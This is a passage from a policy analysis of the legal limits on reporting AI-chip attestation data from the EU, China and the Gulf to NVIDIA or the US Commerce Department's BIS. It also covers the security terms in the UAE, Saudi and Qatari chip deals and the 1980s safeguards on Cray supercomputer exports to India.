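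An operator might try to avoid the problem by replacing the researcher's name with a code. The leading case on coded data concerns the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks. The SRB collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank and passed some to the consulting firm Deloitte, replacing names with codes that only the SRB could match to people. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU bodies, found that the SRB should have told the commenters that Deloitte would receive their data.

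In September 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union set aside a lower court's judgment that had annulled a decision by the European Data Protection Supervisor (*Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data*, 2025). Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice Clarifies the Concept of Personal Data* explains that whether coded data is personal depends partly on whether the recipient can reasonably identify the person. But the duty to inform people applies when an organization collects their data, according to Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025). The case arose under a separate regulation for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* points out that the GDPR defines personal data identically, so the ruling bears directly on private companies too.

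The coded record remains personal data for the operator in Frankfurt because the operator knows who the customer is. It might not be personal data for NVIDIA, but NVIDIA reportedly asks neoclouds for customer lists, which could let it work out whom the code refers to. In either case, the operator would have to tell the researcher about NVIDIA.

A 2025 European Commission proposal, the Digital Omnibus, would have narrowed the definition of personal data. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* on October 22, 2026 that the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, had agreed to keep the existing definition. The European Parliament still had to settle its position before negotiations on the final law could proceed.

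The Council of the European Union wants to write the SRB ruling's reasoning on coded data into the GDPR, as its presidency explained in June in *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026). The Council's later draft, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), added a paragraph on passing coded data to a third party who can identify the person. The added paragraph could matter if NVIDIA could not identify the researcher but forwarded the record to BIS, which could.

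### Sending personal data to a company or an agency

An operator in Frankfurt that sends personal data to the United States needs a legal basis for the transfer. To send data to NVIDIA, it could use standard contractual clauses approved by the European Commission, or the EU-US Data Privacy Framework if NVIDIA has certified that it follows the framework's rules. The EU's General Court upheld the framework in September 2025, and the challenger appealed. Cloud companies use both routes every day, so the operator could probably send NVIDIA the researcher's name without much trouble.

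Sending the data to BIS is harder to justify, because the framework is for companies. Under the GDPR's Article 48, a foreign agency's order to hand over personal data has legal force in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. Without one, the operator needs another ground for the transfer. It might cite important reasons of public interest, but EU or national law must recognize the interest, and the Council's June draft would keep that condition. An operator could argue that the EU's own controls on sensitive exports recognize an interest in stopping smuggling, but nobody has tested that argument on American chip rules.

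Tax cooperation is a closer precedent for a weekly chip report than a criminal investigation is. Several member governments wanted the Omnibus to cover exchanges of personal data with foreign tax authorities. The June draft therefore includes a recital, an explanatory clause, saying that member states should provide safeguards when they exchange data under tax agreements "on a periodic or automated basis". This suggests that EU governments are prepared to support routine reporting to a foreign state when they have agreed to it, but they have no comparable agreement with the United States on chips.

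### The Data Act and everything else in the record

Most of the record is not personal data, but the EU also protects some non-personal data from foreign governments. Article 32 of the Data Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Unlawful international governmental access and transfer of non-personal data*, requires providers of "data processing services" to take "all adequate technical, organisational and legal measures" against foreign government access that would conflict with EU or national law. These providers include cloud companies but not companies that run chips only for their own use.

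*International governmental access to data*, guidance from Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator responsible for the Data Act, states that these rules do not restrict exchanges between companies. The Data Act therefore does not stop the operator from sending NVIDIA the serial number, site, time, firmware version, utilization and bank's name. The operator's contract with the bank might still forbid it to share the name.

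An order from BIS to the operator would be different. The operator would have to work through roughly these steps:

1. It checks whether a treaty with the United States allows the access. If so, it may comply.
2. If there is no such treaty, it checks whether complying could conflict with EU or German law. Trade secrets are one possible source of conflict, and utilization figures or a customer list might well contain them.
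3. If there could be a conflict, it may comply only if the foreign legal system offers certain safeguards. The order must be reasoned, proportionate and specific, for example by identifying a link to particular suspects. A court must also be able to review the operator's objection and take account of interests that EU law protects.
4. If the order might affect national security or defense, the operator must ask the relevant national authority, whose opinion on that point is binding. If it hears nothing within a month, it may refuse the request.
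5. If it does comply, it provides the minimum amount of data that the request allows. It normally tells the customer first, unless that would jeopardize law enforcement.

A standing order to report on 10,000 chips every week would be hard to justify at the third step, because nobody suspects wrongdoing involving most of those chips. A request about seven chips that had stopped responding would be much more specific. The EU and the United States have a treaty on legal assistance, but it covers criminal matters and would not obviously extend to routine reports from law-abiding operators.

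BIS may be able to avoid these steps by getting the data from NVIDIA. The Bundesnetzagentur notes that the rules do not cover data held outside the EU. Once Fleet Intelligence has copied the record to a server in the United States, BIS could demand that copy, and the operator in Frankfurt would never receive an order. A European regulator might reply that the operator failed to take adequate measures if it signed NVIDIA's contract knowing where the data would go. The outcome could also depend on whether the reporting duty came from NVIDIA's commercial terms or from a US license that named the operator, and no court has decided either point.

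The Omnibus could make Article 32 stricter for sensitive sites. The Council's June draft specifies that the conflicts to be prevented include conflicts with national criminal law and with laws protecting a country's "essential security interests". For example, if Germany made it a crime to disclose where its defense ministry rented computing, a cloud company would have to protect information about that location from foreign governments. The new wording would not stop the operator from reporting an ordinary commercial site.

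### China's separate tests for companies and foreign agencies

In Shanghai, the chip in the record would be an H20 or another model that American rules allow in China. If the operator sends the record to NVIDIA, the main issue is whether it contains "important data". Under the Data Security Law, regional and sector authorities catalog such data according to the harm a leak could do to national security or the public interest. DigiChina's English translation, *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), also describes a stricter category, "core" data, which includes data related to national security and the "lifelines" of the economy.

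China relaxed its rules on exporting data in March 2024. A company need not seek a security assessment for important data unless the authorities have told it, or announced publicly, that its data is important (Hao, 2024, *Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-border Data Flows*). Free-trade zones can also publish lists of restricted data, and companies there may export anything not on the list without an assessment. An operator in Shanghai can therefore probably send NVIDIA a commercial chip's serial number, firmware version and utilization.

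The law is also fairly lenient about data on individual customers. A company that sends ordinary personal information on no more than 100,000 people abroad in a year is exempt from the assessment, standard contract and certification that larger exports may require. The exemption does not cover sensitive personal information or operators of "critical information infrastructure", such as major energy or telecommunications systems. An exempt company must still meet its other duties under privacy law, such as notifying the person and obtaining consent where required.

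These freedoms could disappear quickly if the authorities added inventories of AI chips to a catalog, because operators would then need an assessment before sending those inventories abroad. Operators that count as critical infrastructure must also follow the Cybersecurity Law's rules on exporting important data. CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* translates that law as China amended it in October 2025.

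Sending the same record to BIS would be legally much harder, because Article 36 of the Data Security Law forbids organizations in China to give data stored there to foreign "justice or law enforcement institutions" without official approval. The article covers all data, not only important data. The law does not define these institutions, but Chinese authorities could easily count BIS among them because it investigates violations of export law.

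Jones Day's *China's New Data Security Law Restricts Cross-Border Transfers of All Data* (2021) pointed out before the law took effect that the law did not explain what counts as a transfer to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body, or how to get approval for one. It is therefore unclear whether an operator would break Article 36 by sending records to NVIDIA, knowing that BIS will receive them. The fine for a serious violation is up to 5 million yuan (roughly $700,000), less than a day's rent on 10,000 B300s at late-2026 prices. An operator would probably worry more about losing its business license.

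In April 2026, China added two sets of rules that could affect chip reports even if no data law did. One of them, Decree 835, covers foreign laws that China considers an improper use of power beyond a state's borders. White & Case's *China issues new countering improper extraterritorial jurisdiction regulations* explains that the justice ministry can find a foreign measure, such as an export control, improper and prohibit people from enforcing it or helping to enforce it. The decree names no specific measures, but if the ministry made such a finding about the reporting requirement, an operator that then filed reports with BIS would clearly be helping to enforce it.

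NVIDIA would also face risks, because the Chinese government can put foreign companies on a "malicious entity list", freeze their assets in China and restrict their data exports. A Chinese neocloud that lost its chip supply after refusing to report could also sue for damages. Such suits are now a practical possibility. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026) cites a claim under an earlier anti-sanctions law that was settled for 99.7 million yuan.

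The other set, Decree 834, covers gathering information about supply chains. Morgan Lewis sees a direct conflict with audits that foreign laws require. GvW's *State Council Order No. 834* (2026) reads the rule more narrowly, as prohibiting information gathering only when it is done in ways that break other Chinese laws or rules. But GvW adds that China's secrecy and espionage laws are broad enough to make a violation a realistic risk. A visit to count H20s could therefore be risky even if each serial number was harmless. Neither decree had detailed implementing guidance when the two firms wrote.

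### Saudi and Emirati law

The Gulf's data protection laws would obstruct the record less. Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law, enforceable since September 2024, covers information that could identify a person, so it generally would not cover the bank's name or the chip's serial number. If the customer were an individual, the operator would need a permitted purpose for sending the name abroad and could send only as much personal data as necessary. The transfer also must not harm the kingdom's national security or vital interests, and a cautious operator might worry about that condition more if the recipient were a foreign government.

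Sector rules in Saudi Arabia mostly concern the data customers store on the machines. Banks need the central bank's approval to use a cloud outside the kingdom, but the attestation record contains no bank account data, so sending it abroad would not move the bank's data. Government customers are more difficult because the kingdom classifies official information by sensitivity. A neocloud serving a Saudi ministry would have to check whether the ministry's name, site or pattern of use was classified before disclosing it to NVIDIA or BIS.

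In the United Arab Emirates, whether personal data can leave the country depends partly on where the operator has registered. The federal data protection law, which took effect in January 2022, allows transfers to countries with adequate protection, and to other countries on grounds such as consent or a suitable contract. But more than three years later, the government had still not issued the regulations needed to fill in the details. Separate rules generally require companies to keep patient and bank customer records in the country.

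Two financial free zones, the Dubai International Financial Centre and Abu Dhabi Global Market, have their own data protection laws modeled largely on Europe's. Under the Dubai zone's law, a company that receives a request from a public authority must check that the request is valid and proportionate and, where practicable, obtain written assurances that the authority will respect people's rights. A company would therefore have to do more to send the researcher's name to BIS than to send it to NVIDIA. Most other free zones have no data protection law of their own, so a data center in one of them would follow the federal law.

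None of these laws has a general equivalent of China's Article 36 or the EU's Article 32 for non-personal data. An operator in Riyadh or Abu Dhabi could probably send an ordinary chip's record to BIS about as easily as to NVIDIA, unless a contract, license or secrecy law prevented it.

Saudi Arabia has even proposed letting foreign law apply inside some of its data centers. In April 2025, its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law for public comment. It described three kinds of hub:

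- In a **private hub**, a foreign government would use a data center for its own purposes, under its own law and an agreement with Saudi Arabia.
- In an **extended hub**, a company would run the data center under an agreement with a foreign government, whose law would apply there.
- In a **virtual hub**, a provider in Saudi Arabia would host customers' content under the law of an approved foreign country, and Saudi courts would help to enforce that country's orders.

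If the United States were the foreign government behind an extended hub, an American reporting duty there would apply with Saudi consent. A virtual hub would change less, because the draft placed customers' content under foreign law, and the operator's record of its chips is not customer content. Although the draft was written to attract foreign customers rather than to help exporters track chips, it is evidence that a host state can be willing to let foreign law apply on its soil by agreement, even though other states see this as an affront to their authority.

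### How the fields compare

The table applies when the operator sends the record itself and no contract forbids it. "Gulf" means Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and "barred" means prohibited without official approval.

| Field | EU to NVIDIA | EU to BIS | China to NVIDIA | China to BIS | Gulf to NVIDIA | Gulf to BIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial number, time and firmware | Free | Conditional | Free unless listed as important | Barred | Free | Free |
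| Commercial site | Free | Conditional | Free unless listed as important | Barred | Free | Free |
| Secret government site | Conditional | Barred if a national authority objects | Conditional | Barred | Conditional | Conditional |
| Utilization | Free | Conditional, with trade secrets a likely issue | Free unless listed as important | Barred | Free | Free |
| Company as customer | Free | Conditional, with trade secrets a likely issue | Free unless listed as important | Barred | Free | Free |
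| Individual as customer | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Barred | Conditional | Conditional |

The entries for China are based on the assumption that BIS counts as a law enforcement body. Transfers marked "conditional" vary widely in difficulty. Sending an individual's name from Frankfurt to NVIDIA may require signing a standard contract, while sending utilization figures from there to BIS may require persuading a lawyer that an American order meets tests that no court has applied to chips.

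### What a smaller record would change

An operator could send BIS totals for a whole site instead of the full record, send only a pass or fail, or let a local agency check the records. Any of these would keep the researcher's name from BIS and so avoid most of the difficulty under privacy law. The operator or agency would still process the name locally, so local privacy duties would still apply.

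Site totals reveal more about national computing capacity than a single serial number does, so Chinese authorities would have more reason to classify them as important data. Reporting only a pass or fail result avoids this, provided that the rule for passing does not reveal the total.

| Legal obstacle to informing BIS | Site totals | Local agency checks and sends pass or fail | Operator sends pass or fail |
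|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy law in all four places | Mostly vanishes | Mostly vanishes | Mostly vanishes |
| EU protection of trade secrets | Reduced, but total utilization may still be secret | Mostly vanishes | Mostly vanishes |
| EU or national security objections | Remain for sensitive sites | Reduced, since the state controls the answer | Reduced |
| China's controls on important data | May grow | Mostly vanish | Mostly vanish |
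| China's Article 36 | Remains | Answered if Chinese authorities approve | Remains |
| China's Decree 835 | Remains | Answered if Chinese authorities approve | Remains |

Article 36 applies even to a one-word attestation result, because the Data Security Law defines data as "any information record in electronic or other form". A stored "pass" counts as data, just as a year of telemetry does. A cryptographic proof might make approval easier to get, but an operator in Shanghai would still need that approval before informing BIS.

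Having a local agency check the chips and report the result to BIS would fit Chinese law better, because Article 36 already makes Chinese authorities responsible for handling foreign requests, under treaties or "the principle of equality and reciprocity". The operator would then not have to answer a foreign government itself. But Beijing could ask for something comparable in return, and Washington would have to trust the answer of the state its chip controls mainly target.

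The Data Act gives operators in the EU a stronger legal reason to limit the data they send than to send none. Its restrictions apply only where a transfer would conflict with EU or national law, and a bare "pass" from a commercial site is unlikely to disclose a trade secret or identify anyone. An operator asked for more could cite the Act's duty to provide the minimum amount of data. If BIS only needed to know whether 9,950 chips were still in Frankfurt, a list of customers would be hard to justify.

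Laws about stored data don't clearly cover ping timing. A landmark server in London would measure the delay and calculate the distance to a chip in Frankfurt, so the result would never have been held in the EU. But the chip's signed reply would come from Frankfurt and identify the chip. A European or Chinese authority could treat the reply as a data transfer and the calculation as taking place abroad, but neither has said how it would classify a ping.

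An agreement between governments would settle more of these questions than a better proof could. A suitable treaty would make access by BIS legitimate under the EU's Data Act, and Chinese authorities could approve reports under a similar treaty. Huizenga's bill would have the Commerce Department offer flexibility where foreign data laws call for it, which could include accepting a pass-or-fail result from a German agency. Until there is an agreement, an operator in Frankfurt that received an order from BIS could ask the Bundesnetzagentur to help it obtain an official opinion, which might lead to the first ruling on what data an AI chip may send to a foreign government.

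## What Gulf states accepted in return for chips

Since 2024, companies or governments in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar have accepted US security terms, including monitoring, to get advanced chips. They did not wait for a court to decide what an AI chip may report. These deals are the closest thing to direct evidence that a host state will let the exporter monitor the chips. But the US government has mostly announced what subjects the terms cover, not what they require.

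### From one company's promises to national deals

The first deal involved G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. American lawmakers distrusted its dealings with China. G42 cut its business ties with Chinese firms in November 2023, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025). It also removed its Huawei equipment, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. In April 2024, Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 and that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board.

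Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42 came with an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement" between the two companies, which they drafted in consultation with the US and UAE governments. Microsoft says the agreement requires both companies to meet or exceed US standards on cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, data protection and customer identification. By September 2024, a joint compliance committee was meeting quarterly and staff were reviewing progress weekly, according to Microsoft's *Another important step in advancing responsible AI to serve the world* (2024). G42 had also stopped doing business with anyone on the US government's list of restricted parties. TNW reports that Microsoft gained the right to audit how G42 used the technology. A host state might accept oversight by a business partner more readily than by a foreign agency, though Microsoft's investment also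 gave it a financial interest in G42's reputation.

The United States and the UAE reached an agreement between governments during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025. They announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus, with computing reserved for large American cloud companies and other approved providers (U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025)). The UAE promised strict measures against diversion, and both governments said they would work on know-your-customer (KYC) rules.

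The chips came slowly. Microsoft received new licenses in September, and in October the US approved exports to the UAE, but only for American companies. On November 19, the Commerce Department finally cleared G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 NVIDIA Blackwell GB300s each. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements".

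A year later, Qatar got a much larger deal, which allows up to 100,000 chips for QAI, the national AI company, and up to 200,000 for American-operated data centers in the country. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) describes "rigorous security requirements, including on physical and remote access", along with know-your-customer requirements. The Bureau of Industry and Security "will monitor compliance with these requirements on an ongoing ...".

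| Date and deal | Chips | Published security terms | What the announcements leave out | Who monitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024, Microsoft and G42 | Microsoft's licenses under President Biden brought in the equivalent of 21,500 A100s, an older NVIDIA chip | Subjects of the assurance agreement; no business with restricted parties | The agreement's wording and the license conditions | A joint company committee, with oversight from both governments |
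| May 2025, US-UAE framework | Reportedly up to 500,000 a year | Measures against diversion; joint work on KYC; computing reserved for approved providers | What operators must report | Not announced |
| November 2025, G42 and Humain | Equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each | "Rigorous security and reporting requirements" | The requirements | BIS |
| July 2026, license-free access for the UAE government and approved companies | No limit stated | Approved recipients only; existing limits on end uses and end users; recordkeeping | Any separate promises by the recipients | BIS, working with UAE authorities |
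| November 2026, Qatar | Up to 300,000 through 2028 | Physical access, remote access and KYC | The detailed rules and what operators must report | BIS |

The gaps frustrated even supporters of the deals. In January 2026, the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) urged Commerce to turn its "vague mandate" into a public roadmap. Commerce later said that Qatar's security requirements were similar to those in "prior deals with other countries in the region", so the Saudi and Emirati terms probably also cover access and customer checks.

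Those subjects matter a good deal to customers, but the published wording doesn't specify whether the operator sends customers' names to BIS or keeps them on file until an auditor asks. "Ongoing" monitoring could likewise mean a live feed or an annual visit.

### What the July 2026 rule still requires

The rule of July 2026 is the only part of these arrangements with a full public text. Under Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), advanced chips still need a license to enter the UAE unless the final recipient and every end user are on an approved list:

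- UAE government agencies, including the defense ministry and the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

The text does not require anyone to report a chip's location, its utilization or its customers' names, and it does not mention G42's monitoring system. Most of the remaining duties concern the shipment. Companies must keep records of exports under licenses and license exceptions. Exporters that use a related exception for military and other sensitive goods must also file the same electronic export data that a license would require. Approval does not override US restrictions on particular end uses and end users, so Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) advises companies to keep fully reviewing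 restricted parties, end uses, sanctions and records. BIS also has an export control officer in the UAE.

None of this involves reports from a running chip. Reporting conditions are usually written into a license, so when BIS dropped the license requirement, it gave up its most obvious way to attach one to later shipments. The conditions on the chips it approved in 2025 may still apply, and G42 may have made other promises in private.

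The UAE's defense ministry, which may well have secret sites to protect, can receive the most advanced chips on the published terms without sending any location reports. The July rule therefore does not prove that a Gulf military accepted observation.

The rule's main benefit for companies is speed and certainty. BIS expects it to eliminate only about 50 license applications a year, saving 25 hours of form-filling and $950, but G42 had waited six months after the May 2025 framework for its first approval under President Trump.

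G42's and Core42's approvals expire on April 6, 2027, about nine months after the rule took effect, unless BIS gives notice otherwise. If they are not US companies by then, they must apply again. BIS says it will judge companies that seek the related exception partly on their "compliance capabilities and track record", and it would presumably judge a new request from G42 similarly. G42 therefore has a strong reason to keep its data centers open to American scrutiny, even if no published rule requires it.

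In September 2026, according to TNW, Bloomberg reported that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. G42 declined to comment. The talks suggest that monitoring has not settled Washington's doubts about G42, because the nationality of its owners would otherwise matter much less.

### Inside G42's regulated environment

G42 keeps restricted American chips in what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment (RTE), which consists of secure buildings, staff rules and software that it developed with guidance from both governments. Semafor reports that the computing equipment is physically separate from systems such as security cameras and cooling, so an attacker cannot reach the servers through a poorly protected camera. G42 buys the hardware only from Western countries. It screens customers, staff and visitors, and Chinese nationals may not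 work in the data centers.

G42 also lists continuous monitoring and logging among the environment's features, alongside controls on who can enter the building or log in to the machines. Semafor describes wide-ranging telemetry that lets G42 notice changes in computing use as they happen, including a pattern that might mean a customer is training a model large enough to raise national security concerns. Cloud customers worry about this kind of inference. In these accounts the telemetry goes to G42, and neither describes BIS as receiving a copy, although the unpublished reporting requirements could call for one.

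In February 2026, G42 announced a plan to provide more information. Its "Common Operating Picture" is supposed to give "continuous, verifiable visibility" into where the chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorized. The company also intends to track the chips' use down to individual tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. Jacob Helberg, a State Department official, told a House committee that the system could give American policymakers "total transparency" (Combs, 2026, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*).

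Tracking tokens could mean counting them or copying them. Suppose the Jakarta bank ran a customer-service chatbot on G42's chips. An hourly token count would show how many people were asking for help, and a jump at midnight might reveal that the bank's payment system had failed. A copy of the tokens would contain the conversations themselves. G42 has not published the design, but it says the purpose is to track how much computing is in use, so a count seems far more likely.

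G42 calls the tracking cryptographic. Cryptography can hide a record or prove that nobody has altered it, and the company's announcement is about the second use. In it, G42 promises transparency, traceability and assurance about who is using the chips, but does not offer a way to prove compliance while keeping a customer's activity secret.

It is also unclear how much of the system exists. When G42 won its first approval in November 2025, it said the licensing built on a "common operating picture" that the two countries had developed together (AAP's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*). Three months later, it announced only an "intent" to build one. After the two governments met on March 26, the State Department described the RTE as operational but said G42 and its American partners were still "exploring" the operating picture, according to Bloomberg Law's *US, UAE to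 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, which also covers the July rule, describes the operating picture as a pilot that gives "US partners" a real-time view, but does not specify whether those partners are agencies or companies.

There is good evidence that a secure environment monitored by G42 itself is acceptable. A public promise and a pilot are the only evidence so far for accepting a live American view of the chips.

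### What Gulf officials have said about being watched

Emirati officials have advertised the monitoring instead of complaining about it. The embassy's page presents token tracking and real-time checks as reasons for Americans to trust the UAE. It also lists a US customs facility at Abu Dhabi's airport, where American officers inspect travelers and enforce US law. The customs facility and Saudi Arabia's draft law on data hubs both suggest that Gulf governments can tolerate foreign authority on their soil when they have agreed to it.

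Yousef Al Otaiba, the UAE ambassador to Washington, also welcomed the November 2025 approval as part of a new "Gold Standard" for protecting chips, data and access (Al Otaiba (2025), in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization*). In a later statement on the embassy's page, he said the UAE was "all in on American tech" and was not hedging. When the July rule came out, G42 credited years of compliance work and promised to maintain "rigorous safeguards". It did not object to any of the terms.

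One sign of unease is the origin of G42's secure systems, which Semafor traces to the Cloud Act, a 2018 US law that requires American cloud companies to hand over customers' data in criminal investigations even if the data is stored abroad. The UAE and other countries saw that law, and similar Chinese ones, as eroding their control over their own data. G42 therefore developed its systems partly to guard against foreign access, and later used them to reassure the US government. Both aims can be met if Washington can see where chips are and who uses them, but not what customers store on them. Core42 also has to reassure customers about access to their data. In The Circuit's *Core42 walks tightrope between AI growth and global regulation*, one of its executives says the company takes account of the Cloud Act, European privacy law and the UAE's own rules so that customers feel "comfortable and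 confident".

The reported causes of the long delay in 2025 were mostly in Washington. Sheikh Tahnoon and G42 executives traveled there repeatedly to ask for chips. Brad Smith said Microsoft had nearly run out of computing capacity in the UAE while it waited for licenses, according to Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access* (2025). One analyst blamed the Trump administration's limited "bandwidth". Gulf negotiators may have resisted some reporting terms in private, but there is no public account of a Gulf government holding up a deal over monitoring.

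All these statements come from people with something to gain by sounding content. G42 was either waiting for a license or worried about the next one, and an embassy's job is to make its country look reliable. G42's chairman also helps run national security policy, so a disagreement between the company and the government would probably not become public. Nearly all the statements are Emirati, and Commerce's announcements about Humain and QAI quote neither company.

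### Why the deals were signed

G42's behavior fits the idea that the chips were worth the disclosure. It gave up Chinese business, accepted Microsoft's oversight and then volunteered for closer tracking after it had its first approval. It still needed approval for far more chips, and each disclosure was in effect a way to get it. The Middle East Institute estimates that a gigawatt of computing needs roughly 500,000 chips, so the planned 5-gigawatt campus would need about 2.5 million. The 35,000 chips that G42 could buy in November 2025 are 1.4% of that.

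G42 was also unlikely to escape American rules by changing suppliers. Semafor reports that G42 was building relationships with AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm, which are also American. Its signature therefore shows only that it preferred the disclosure to losing the chips.

The Gulf states may instead have accepted only light disclosure. The public terms for Qatar partly support this reading, because two-thirds of the chips are for data centers that American companies will run. Those companies already answer to US law wherever they operate, and Qatar gives up little secrecy of its own when they report on themselves. The May 2025 framework likewise reserved the Abu Dhabi campus for American cloud companies and approved providers. No published term requires telemetry. But the KYC rules and G42's plan to track every token are more intrusive than a weekly list of serial numbers. The burden may therefore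 be light for the host state but heavy for cloud customers, who took no part in the negotiations.

Alliance and investment probably did more than either to decide who got chips and when. The UAE has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, and Qatar agreed in May 2025 to an economic partnership worth at least $1.2 trillion. The October 2025 approvals for American companies came after the UAE agreed to reciprocal investments. In the July rule, BIS cited the UAE's export controls but also its military partnership with the US and its role in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) tied the decision to the UAE's growing role in US strategy toward Iran. Qatar and the UAE signed a US-led declaration on protecting AI supply chains eight days before the Qatar deal, according to Al-Monitor's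 *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026).

The autumn of 2025 is the best test of how much security measures mattered to US approval. In October, when the US left G42 out of its approvals, Semafor judged that the company's protocols already met industry standards and that it had few upgrades left to offer. The Commerce Department approved G42 about six weeks later. G42 may have made concessions in the unpublished terms, but a change in politics explains the timing at least as well.

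Some Democrats in Congress suspect that a business deal influenced the chip approvals. At the February 2026 hearing, they pointed out that a firm linked to Sheikh Tahnoon had bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, a Trump family cryptocurrency company, months before the approvals. Helberg rejected any link, saying that the United States wants to export AI chips anyway, and TNW notes that no one has made a finding of improper conduct.

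The most likely account combines these explanations. Buyers had to accept security terms because Washington had restricted large chip exports to the Gulf for fear that the chips would reach China. Once a buyer had accepted them, its money and military ties helped determine how soon it received chips. The Gulf is therefore a weak guide to Malaysia or Indonesia, which also want American chips but cannot offer a trillion dollars or comparable help against Iran.

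Signing an agreement is also easier than complying with it over time. The first advanced NVIDIA chips under the new partnership had reached the UAE by May 2026, so the longest operating record is well under a year. Microsoft has run older chips there for longer, but it is an American company. There are no published audit results for G42 or Humain, and QAI's deal is less than two weeks old.

### Whether anyone was offered a more private option

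The published terms of these deals don't let the buyer choose between fuller and narrower reports, and they don't mention a pass-or-fail result, a verifier run by the host or a proof that hides workloads. The reported additions all moved toward more disclosure, from company audits in 2024 to know-your-customer rules and then to G42's plan for real-time tracking.

Without such a choice, the deals cannot show whether a more private design would change who agrees. Showing that would require a buyer that refused full reports and then accepted limited ones for the same chips at about the same price. The Gulf cases include no such refusal. Governments that accepted a more revealing arrangement would presumably have accepted a less revealing one too, but they did not need a more private design to agree.

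G42 welcomed the July rule as a whole, so we cannot infer from its reaction how much it would have given up for privacy alone. The rule's published duties are lighter than the "reporting requirements" of November 2025, but BIS also dropped the license, raised the UAE's standing in the export rules and made other sensitive goods easier to buy.

The Commerce Department could easily improve the evidence by publishing the Qatar terms. If QAI has to send BIS more than the American operators in Qatar do, the deal would be stronger evidence of acceptance, because Qatar would have agreed to reports on its own state company. If both only have to keep records for inspection, the deal would be evidence that Qatar accepts something much milder than a reporting chip.

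G42's position has to be settled by April 6, 2027. A new agreement could in principle include a narrower form of proof, but the reported talks are about selling the company to American owners, and redesigning a chip's report would not change who owns the data center.

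## What buyers of earlier supercomputers let the exporter inspect

The Gulf deals are too recent to show how a host behaves once foreign monitoring has become routine. American supercomputer exports provide a longer record. In the 1980s and 1990s, the United States and Japan made nearly all of the world's fastest computers, which could forecast the weather or help design a nuclear weapon. The US government let some foreign buyers have one if they signed a security plan that set out who could use the machine and how the seller or US officials could check.

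### India's weather computer

India wanted a supercomputer to predict the monsoon. It could produce a ten-day forecast in five hours, while a slower machine would take more than 150. But American officials feared that the technology would reach the Soviet Union, India's main arms supplier, or help India build weapons. In December 1986, after a year of deadlock, the two sides reached a tentative agreement on safeguards. The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations* reported that the United States had demanded that Americans operate the computer and be free to make surprise inspections, and that India had opposed both demands as infringements of its sovereignty. The terms were secret, but observers widely believed that Washington had dropped both demands.

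If the observers were right, this is the closest recorded case to a test of whether milder terms change who agrees, because India refused one form of inspection and then accepted a lighter one. The exporter also held back computing power. India had asked for a Cray XMP-24, which has two processors, but in October 1987 it settled for the single-processor XMP-14, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. A minister assured the Rajya Sabha (1987), the upper house of India's parliament, that the smaller machine used identical processors and met the country's needs. The lighter inspection and the smaller machine may be unconnected, but a buyer that wins milder terms may have to accept less computing power in return.

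The weather center, NCMRWF, dedicated the machine on March 25, 1989. *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996) says it remained under "direct US security" until 1994. That could still fit the reported concession, because Americans can guard a computer without operating it.

The limits on access had some effect. In May 1992, the Times of India reported that Indian engineers had tried to use the Cray for urgent calculations on a combat aircraft and missiles and had been refused. Stuart Auerbach recounted the episode in a 1993 Washington Post article, reprinted in *Delayed delivery obsoleted a Cray XMP-EA SN1205 before delivery* (2021). Cray cited the refusal as evidence that its safeguards worked, while the Indian press treated it as American highhandedness.

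### The Cray that never left Wisconsin

Cray built a second machine, priced at $10 million, for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. The Bush administration then spent two years arguing over how to keep it from helping nuclear and missile work, and in December 1992 India gave up waiting. India had meanwhile put $10 million into building the Param, a supercomputer that linked many small, widely available processors. Lisa Kjaer of Cray's Washington office told Auerbach that Cray's machine was superior, but not by enough to overcome India's anger at giving up control over how it was used. Cray had lost the sale and wanted looser rules, so her account probably gives the safeguards too much weight relative to the delay.

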